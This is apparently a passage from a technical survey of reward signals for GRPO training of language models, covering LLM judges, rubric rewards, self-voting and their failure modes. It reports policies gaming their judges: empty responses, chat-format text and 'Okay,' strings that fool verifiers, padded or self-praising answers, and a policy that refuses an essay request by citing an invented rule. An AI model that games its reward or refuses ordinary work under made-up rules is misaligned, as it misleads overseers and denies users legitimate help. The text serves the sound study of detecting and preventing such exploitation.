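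An experiment supports this explanation. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so self-solving can't be the whole explanation. Removing the question is also least practical for free-text answers, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two phrases mean the same thing.

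Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably fix this either. Zhao and colleagues had each judge write out its reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. This lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on Multi-subject RLVR, a set of questions from many fields, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K.

### What happens under GRPO

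In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) repeated the experiment with GRPO ten times on MATH and ten times on GSM8K, and five of the MATH runs and three of the GSM8K runs collapsed. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses out of the 8,000 the policy wrote. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and the judge was Qwen3-30B, which output a single yes or no.

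The main trick the policy learned was to output an empty response. Across both datasets, 88% of the wrong responses that the judge accepted were empty. The policy also learned to output text that imitates chat formatting, such as repetitions of the word "Assistant". No one had shown the policy these tricks, but each is easy to produce by chance, so GRPO had examples of them to reinforce.

Such a small policy rarely gets reward by answering correctly, so it gains relatively more from exploiting the judge. Three MATH runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold of 200, so stronger policies may be less prone to this failure. But about 15% of the responses the judge accepted were still wrong.

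The choice of verifier also mattered, and tests on fixed strings did not predict how a verifier would perform in training. Li and colleagues searched for short strings that fool judges, and the strings they found almost never fooled General-Reasoner's verifier. But when that verifier supplied the reward, all five training runs collapsed. The policy wrote solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the verifier filled in its own answer and approved it. A fixed set of attack strings could not reveal this exploit because it relied on unfinished solutions.

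### Hardening the judge

One fix is to train the judge on responses it wrongly accepts. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, typically an opener such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode". They labelled all of these as wrong and added them to Multi-sub RM's 160,000 training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten test strings only 0.1% of the time on average, though none of the ten had been in its training data. It matched GPT-4o's level of agreement with human annotators, so it had not learned to reject everything. They did not use it as a reward in training.

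Li and colleagues tested a hardened judge in training. To find attack strings, they took short continuations to which each judge assigned high probability after a question, and kept those that changed its verdict from NO to YES. This search favours ordinary text that a policy might write. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, even replacing a wrong response with "Okay," changed the verdict on 85% of MATH questions. They then fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 examples, half correct answers and half a mixture of attack strings and realistic wrong answers.

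| Ten GRPO runs on MATH | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 |
| Share of accepted responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Policy's true accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 | 0 |
| Runs that ended with very short responses | 5 | 2 |

A few disastrous runs account for much of the first row's average, as its distance from the median shows. Hardening prevented those disasters and stopped nearly all the empty responses from earning a reward. None of the ten GSM8K runs collapsed either, but two MATH runs were still unhealthy at the end, with responses averaging under 30 words.

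A judge trained to resist attack strings may still be fooled by strings unlike those it trained on. Omni-Judge, a verifier based on Llama, still had a false-positive rate of about 32% on strings from other model families after fine-tuning on attack strings from Llama models. Most of the training strings belonged to a few types. When Li and colleagues gave nine types equal weight, the rate fell to 10%. They also found strings that fooled the published judge of Zhao and colleagues on up to 9.6% of MATH questions, although the original ten strings no longer worked on it. That figure counts a question if any string in a large pool succeeds, so a single string would fool the judge less often.

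### Asking a model only when the rule rejects

Another way to limit a language model's mistakes is to use it to check only the answers that a rule rejects, as Huang and colleagues did. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters for this purpose.

Xu and colleagues measured how often the rule rejected correct answers. They ran GRPO on 5,000 hard maths questions, with eight responses to each, and had two larger language models recheck the rejected answers. Early in training, the rule rejected all eight responses to 50% of the questions, while the larger models rejected all eight for only 35%. In the 15% of questions that make up the difference, GRPO treated correct responses the same as wrong ones. By the end of training, the rule had wrongly rejected at least one response to about half of the questions.

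Suppose the rule has a false-positive rate $a_1$ and a false-negative rate $b_1$, and the model has rates $a_2$ and $b_2$ on the answers it rechecks. The combined rates are

$$a = a_1 + (1-a_1)\,a_2, \qquad b = b_1 b_2.$$

With $a_1 = 0$, $b_1 = 0.14$, $a_2 = 0.05$ and $b_2 = 0.20$, the combination accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 2.8% of correct ones. $J$ rises from 0.86 to 0.92. But if the policy solves a question only 5% of the time, about half of the accepted responses to it are wrong, compared with none with the rule alone. The small model can only change a 0 to a 1, so it can add false positives but can't remove any.

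In practice, the gains have outweighed this drawback. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV raised average scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points while adding 6% to the time per training step. They do not report the false-positive rate of TinyV's model, so it is hard to judge how a longer run or a stronger policy would fare. Huang and colleagues' combination of a rule and a language model gained 2.3 points in maths and 3.6 points on science questions, where the rule alone missed more than half of the correct answers.

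A much more accurate verifier can improve the trained policy surprisingly little. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward led to a policy only 0.8 points better. One reason may be that the policies trained with Math-Verify learned to box their answers as it requires, which would remove many of the false rejections that lowered its accuracy on a fixed test.

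An inaccurate judge can make the policy worse. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Judging a proof

Comparing answers doesn't work for proofs, because a proof has no final answer to extract and two correct proofs of the same theorem may have little in common. Lean can check formal proofs, but only those, and most mathematicians and language models write proofs in ordinary prose.

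DeepSeek, which had left proofs out of R1-Zero's training, later trained a judge for them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds, and gives the proof a score. Human experts supplied the scores for training: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fundamental flaw. DeepSeek trained the verifier itself with GRPO. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $\hat s$, the main part of the reward is

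$$1 - |s - \hat s|.$$

A verifier that gives full marks to a proof the expert scored at 0.5 therefore gets a reward of 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier could earn it while listing faults that don't exist. DeepSeek trained a second judge, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. It then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier got no reward for a correct score if the meta-verifier rated its analysis 0.

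The trained verifier supplied the reward for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for reporting a fault than for falsely claiming that a proof was correct. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each one and used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported faults. DeepSeek could then label new training data for the verifier with less human work. The method needs no reference proof, but every check after the experts' original scores depends on a learned model. If the verifier and meta-verifier both miss the same kind of gap, the policy can learn to write proofs that contain it.

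Judging without a reference also becomes harder as policies improve. *Variation in Verification* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi describe, tested a verifier that had no reference answer. It rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones, presumably because the stronger models' mistakes were more convincing. If it accepted 90% of correct responses in both cases, its $J$ would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The study did not use the verifier in training, but a judge of proofs faces the same difficulty, and a reliable reward matters most on the hardest problems.

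### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Some methods keep the reference answer but remove the verifier. In VeriFree, which Gupta and Joshi survey, the policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer.

To see why this works, write $z$ for the reasoning, $y$ for the answer the policy would give after it, and $y^*$ for the reference. If a program gave a reward of 1 for an exact match, the average reward for reasoning $z$ would be

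$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

VeriFree uses the right-hand side directly, so the policy doesn't need to sample an answer. In the sum-of-primes example, the policy might give "77" a probability of 0.9 after response A's reasoning and 0.02 after response C's reasoning, where the sum comes to 75. These probabilities are the rewards. Response D's reasoning also leads to 77 because its errors cancel, so it gets a high reward, as it would from an answer check.

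The reward now depends on the policy's own weights, which adds a term to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big].$$

The first part reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. The second trains the policy to give that answer after such reasoning, as in ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions.

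The method has no judge that an opener or an empty response could fool, and the policy doesn't see the reference while it reasons. But the method matches exact wording, so it brings back the false rejections that led developers to use language models. If the policy's reasoning ends with the force "falls to 50%", it may give the reference word "halved" a low probability. Gupta and Joshi note that adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly.

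RLPR, a related method, averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. Suppose the reference is "the force is halved", with each word a token, and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.07 and averaging gives 0.70, so one unexpected word lowers the average much less. However, after reasoning that wrongly concludes that the force is doubled, the probability of "halved" might be only 0.001, and the average would still be 0.68. GRPO would magnify that small gap, along with irrelevant gaps of the same size.

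Even so, RLPR's scores seem to separate right from wrong answers well. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, a response humans labeled correct scored higher than one they labeled wrong about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a language model. (These are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50%.) But this test measured only the scores, not how much the trained policy improves. Papers that used different graders for the final evaluation also reported different results for the same method.

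### Letting the responses vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) checks answers by vote, so it needs no verifier or reference answer. The policy answers a question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Responses that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The table shows three possible votes on the sum-of-primes question, with eight responses each.

| The eight answers | Label from the vote | Advantage if the answer matches | Advantage if it doesn't | Rewards that are right |
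|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 four times, 78 twice, 75, 76 | 77 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| 78 three times, 77 twice, 75, 76, 58 | 78 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 3 of 8 |
| 78 twice, 75, 76, 58, 60, 93, 100 | 78 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6 of 8 |

In the first row, the vote works as well as an answer key. In the second, GRPO reinforces the wrong answer and makes the two correct responses less likely. In the third, the label is wrong, but six of the eight responses correctly get a reward of 0 because they give other wrong answers.

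The pattern in the third row is common on hard questions. At the start of one TTRL run that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct. In the third row, 75% of the rewards are correct, but GRPO gives all the positive advantage to a wrong answer and pushes the model toward it more strongly than in any other row.

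Voting can produce large gains on small sets of questions. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2% by training on the exam questions without their answers. If a policy's most common answer is right more often than a typical single attempt, training the policy toward that answer can make each attempt nearly as accurate as the vote. Some of the gain may come from memory, though, because the model had probably already seen these questions.

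The vote can't correct an error that most responses share. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong for 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of 2024 AIME questions. Training then strengthens the error. In another experiment, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% more. Average accuracy still stayed flat or rose because the policies had become more consistent on problems they could already solve.

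In longer training, the reward can stop reflecting whether answers are correct. Voting rewards agreement, so a policy that answered "1" to every question would earn the full reward. One large study tried several rewards based only on the policy's own outputs. Training eventually collapsed with every one of them, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one of its voting runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In a separate study, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward rose.

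A little outside checking prevents much of this damage. *JURY-RL* (2026), another of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, accepted the winning answer as a label only if a Lean proof confirmed it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. Translating answers into Lean introduces errors, but a wrong answer now has to win the vote and pass the proof check to become a label.

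Even a poor verifier can help if it doesn't decide the label alone. One method used a software tool to check responses, and only 25% to 39% of those it approved were correct. Discarding the rejected responses made training worse, but giving the approved ones more weight in the vote beat plain voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In the second row of the table, suppose the tool approves only the two responses that answered 77, and each approved response counts as two votes. Then 77 wins by four votes to three. If the tool had approved only the response that answered 58, then 58 would have had two votes, and the label would not have changed.

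Providing correct labels for some of the problems also works if the problems are chosen well. Labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Random selection probably puts too many labels on problems where the vote was already right.

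## What supplies the reward when there is no right answer to check?

A cover letter, advice about a quarrel or a reply to a worried patient can be good in many ways, so there is no reference answer to compare it with. GRPO still needs a number for each response, and a learned judge supplies it. Developers build the judge in four main ways: they train a preference model that outputs only a score, train a language model to reason before it scores, give a language model a written rubric, or have the policy grade its own responses.

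### A score learned from preferences

A preference reward model, like the one behind R1's helpfulness reward, takes little compute to run, but its standard of quality is only implicit in the comparisons it learned from, so a developer can't look up why one response scored higher than another.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares scores for two responses to a prompt asking for a sentence with the word "dense". Both responses gave an acceptable sentence about a forest. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading open reward model, scored them 33.1 and 8.0. A language model working from a checklist scored them 97.3 and 96.6, which seems fairer. But in a GRPO group of just these two responses, both pairs of scores give advantages of +1 and −1. The checklist's closer scores help only if the group also contains clearly better or worse responses, or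 if training gives near-ties less weight, as Dr. GRPO does.

### A judge that reasons first

A generative reward model, such as the one in DeepSeek-V4's recipe, writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, built judges of this kind in three steps:

1. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned about roughly 164,000 responses and scored each from 0 to 9.
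2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate both the reasoning and the scores.
3. GRPO trained these smaller judges further. If the large model's score was $s$ and the judge's was $\hat s$, the judge's reward was $1 - (\hat s - s)^2/81$, or −1 if it gave no valid score.

A judge that gave a score of 5 where the large model gave 8 got a reward of $1 - 9/81 = 0.89$. A program computes this reward, but the reference score comes from another model.

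The finished judge then scored responses for a policy that was also training with GRPO. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gave 8 a probability of 0.7 and 7 a probability of 0.3, the reward was 7.7. Such a judge needs a lot of compute because it reasons. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the judge.

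### From a rubric to an advantage

A rubric states in writing what makes a response good. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write a separate rubric for each medical or science prompt, with a reference answer to consult. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the body. In the reference answer, a full correction is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended starting dose is about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky. The table shows four invented responses scored with the rubric, cut to four criteria, and the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave each label.

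| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (important) | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Says the test results indicate severe acidosis (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about correcting too fast (pitfall avoided) | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
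| **Weight of the criteria met** | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +1.35 | +0.42 | −0.42 | −1.35 |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, answers yes or no for each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The four rewards have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.33, which gives response A an advantage of $(1.00 - 0.55)/0.33 = 1.35$. All four responses meet the optional criterion, so it doesn't affect their advantages. An answer check is a rubric with one criterion that a program can test.

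Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall, but a single score doesn't show which criteria earned the reward.

### A policy that grades itself

Kimi K2 compares its own responses to open-ended prompts, and training has to turn such comparisons into rewards. Liu and colleagues also tested judges that compare pairs, and they set each response's reward to the share of comparisons it won against the rest of its group. Suppose a judge ranks four cover letters consistently. They win 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their three comparisons, so their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A group of four excellent letters would get the same numbers as a group of four terrible ones. Comparing every pair is also slow. Eight responses make 28 pairs, and training took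 about six times as long as with a judge that scored each response separately.

A model that grades itself may give high scores to its own bad habits, and training would then strengthen them. Moonshot guards against this by updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers. If the judge prefers a wrong solution to a correct one, a program can detect the mistake, and training can correct the judge. This helps with open-ended writing only if better judgement in maths or code carries over, because no program can check which of two cover letters is better.

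### Judge errors and rubric errors

A rubric reward can be wrong in two ways. One is a *judge error*, where the criterion is sound but the judge misapplies it. Suppose that response C recommends the full 780 mEq but mentions 150 mEq in passing, and the judge wrongly credits it with the essential criterion. C's reward rises from 0.41 to 0.76, above B's, and its advantage changes from −0.42 to +0.37, so GRPO reinforces a dangerous recommendation.

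Now suppose the judge makes no mistakes, but response A also contains a false claim about another drug. None of the four criteria covers that claim, so A still gets full marks. This is a *rubric error*, which a better judge cannot fix because the criteria omit something that matters.

Judge errors are common. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on the harder half of disputed rubric items, in which the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. The causes fell into three groups of similar size:

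- The response met only part of a criterion with several requirements.
- The judge treated something as stated when the response only implied it or left it out.
- The response covered a related idea or the general topic, but not the specific point.

*MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when a response scores high on a criterion without containing the information or action the criterion requires. Its method explicitly checks whether the required content is present and adapts the rubric. On medical tasks, this method consistently did better than GRPO with fixed rubrics.

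### What a weak judge does in training

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how judge errors affect a policy by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but had no influence on training. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time and the strong judge 92%.

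Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the last check. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Wrongly credited, medical | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

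The 39% at the start is much higher than in an earlier test, where only about 10% of the weak judge's medical verdicts were wrong credits. The difference arises because the 39% covers only newly credited criteria. Borderline criteria are more likely to switch from "no" to "yes" between checks, and the judge is more likely to be wrong about them.

The wrong share of new credits could have risen to 65% without the policy producing more wrong ones. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong and the number of right ones falls from 61 to 21, the wrong share becomes 65%. But other results point to exploitation. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the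 strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weak medical judge.

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs only the policy. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and training software then compares how probable those responses are with and without the rubric:

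$$\Delta = \text{average per token of}\ \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big].$$

As $\Delta$ rises towards zero, the policy's ordinary responses become more like those it would write if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of the run. A developer could therefore stop training when $\Delta$ stops rising. But $\Delta$ measures progress towards the rubric, so it would probably not reveal an error in the rubric itself.

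### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

The strong judge's medical policy beat the base model on 85.8% of prompts when the three-model panel used the rubric. When the same panel compared the responses without a rubric, it preferred the base model on 78.4%. The panel also rated both policies' responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

| Quality, judged without a rubric | Change after training |
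|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help to explain this pattern. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require a claim to be true or something to be absent. It is much harder to list every way a medical answer could mislead than to list what a good one should mention. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to 42.5%, while the share it met of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

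The stronger judge still reduced the loss of quality. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak medical judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. But no policy beat its base model when evaluated without the rubric, even though the strong judge made far fewer mistakes.

This evidence is limited because no human compared the trained policies' responses with the base model's, and the three panel models may favor the same kinds of responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each policy only once and did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

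An earlier result suggests that adding penalties may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls the models write have little effect. HealthBench may also be the wrong test, because about 76% of its weight rewards responses for containing something, so a policy that pads its answers could do well on it.

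### Which biases does a policy find first?

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added one known bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on rubric scores from a larger Qwen model. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a blessing.

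They tested four biases on two tasks, and the policy exploited six of the eight combinations. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor responses than in good ones.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversation | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
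| Medical conversation | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical conversation | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy took longer to exploit features that usually appeared in poor responses. GRPO reinforces whole responses, so it also reinforces features that often appear in good ones. It reinforces a feature of poor responses only if the bonus for that feature makes up for their lower scores. The two biases that the policy never exploited were the fixed format in medical conversation and blessings in instruction following. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the policy to discover.

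Exploitation usually grew quickly once it began. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues directly prompted the untrained policy to use that format, it did so 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training without an added bias, and 36.1% after training with the self-praise bonus. The problem would not have been visible in a short run, because nothing looked wrong for the first 450 steps.

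Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when exploitation began from training logs. It had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not to which bias they had added. It detected all six cases by comparing responses from different stages of training, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. An exploit such as a favourite phrase may look harmless in one response and become obvious only when it appears in many.

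### When the evaluator is fooled too

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons could avoid these problems. They trained policies against judges of different sizes and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b, the model whose verdicts the judges had learned from.

Policies trained with judges that gave a score without reasoning eventually got nearly full marks from their judge but low scores from gpt-oss-120b. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Giving the largest judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b improved its agreement with that model on a fixed test, but policies still exploited the judge.

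When reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters supplied the reward, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the trained policies kept rising, with a sharp increase after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found that all of them used the same trick to score well. Asked for a short essay on habits for success, for example, the policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against the trick, but the model still failed to detect it.

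The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's responses above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above several much stronger models.

The reasoning judges probably inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses when they learned to imitate its reasoning, so tricks that fooled the judges also fooled gpt-oss-120b when it scored the policies. Liu and colleagues also trained judges with GRPO alone, without the imitation step. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well without imitation (85.1 instead of 85.9, where 100 is perfect), but policies trained against the GRPO-only judges got low scores from gpt-oss-120b. A second language model is therefore a useful check only if its weaknesses differ from those of the training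 judge. In this case, people found the problem by reading a sample of responses.

### What these rewards gain

Despite these failures, rubric rewards can improve a policy much more than fine-tuning on good answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 20.4% after fine-tuning on expert answers. The table shows its scores after GRPO with rewards based on different information.

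| | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge gives an overall score without a rubric** | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| **Judge uses a rubric written by a model** | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom-right cell, the model that wrote the rubric saw the reference answer. A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and both together added 12. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so model-written rubrics can be just as useful if the model has a good answer to work from. Without one, the model may leave out important points or include wrong ones, and these errors pass into the reward. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

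Some of the gain may reflect the judge's preferences, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and scored the final responses in the paper's main experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that policies could exploit this model. But the judge's preferences can't explain all of the gain. In the science experiment, the rubric-trained policy's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, was up to 7% higher in relative terms than that of a policy trained on overall scores without rubrics.

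*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two different judges and found that the less accurate one produced the better policy. That judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored responses against a checklist written for each prompt. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, it picked the better response 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the other judge, Skywork's reward model.

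| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork reward model | Qwen judge, no checklist | Qwen judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (detailed instructions) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | **75.3** |
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | **84.1** |
| Arena-Hard (general requests, adjusted for style) | 42.8 | **50.3** | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests, adjusted for length) | 36.2 | **41.5** | 33.4 | 37.1 |

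The judge did better with a checklist than without one in every row. Compared with Skywork's model, the checklist judge was better for detailed instructions and worse for general requests, so the paper's title overstates the result. The checklist judge was also much weaker on RewardBench's safety questions, at 71.4% against 93.0%, and the paper does not recommend it for safety training.

These results may not carry over to GRPO. The paper used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on fixed pairs of better and worse responses. The pairs came from the policy before training, so training could not keep uncovering new weaknesses in the judge. The paper also kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on some criterion, which removed near-ties whose small differences GRPO would have magnified.

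### Can programs check the rubric?

Programs can test some rubric criteria, such as a word limit or a required phrase. Leaving all such criteria to programs would give the judge fewer chances to make mistakes. The checklist paper tried this by having a language model write a program for any item it was confident a program could test exactly. The paper then averaged the program's score, either 0 or 100, with the judge's score.

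Combining a program with a checklist judge can catch mistakes that either would miss alone. When asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, a model produced gibberish in several languages, which the program scored 100 and the judge scored 0. The benchmark results were less clear. On FollowBench, programs alone reached 73.6, the judge alone 73.8, and both together 75.3. But on instructions about format, where programs should be most useful, the judge alone scored 68.7 and the combination only 64.0. When training started from a base model without instruction tuning, leaving out the programs raised the FollowBench score from 51.7 to 55.3.

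Many important criteria are also hard to turn into a program. In the bicarbonate example, a program could search for "150 mEq", but it would accept a response that advised against that dose. The easiest criteria to program usually check whether a response contains something, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics already give these criteria too much weight. Replacing the judge with programs could therefore reduce judge errors but make rubric errors worse.

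GRPO can also restore the judge's influence late in training. Suppose program checks supply 80% of the reward and a learned judge supplies the other 20%. Once the policy passes every program check, only the judge's part varies. If the judge gives full marks to two of four responses and zero to the other two, the rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the judge supplied the whole reward. Dr. GRPO would give +0.1 and −0.1, which keeps the judge's influence in proportion to its weight.
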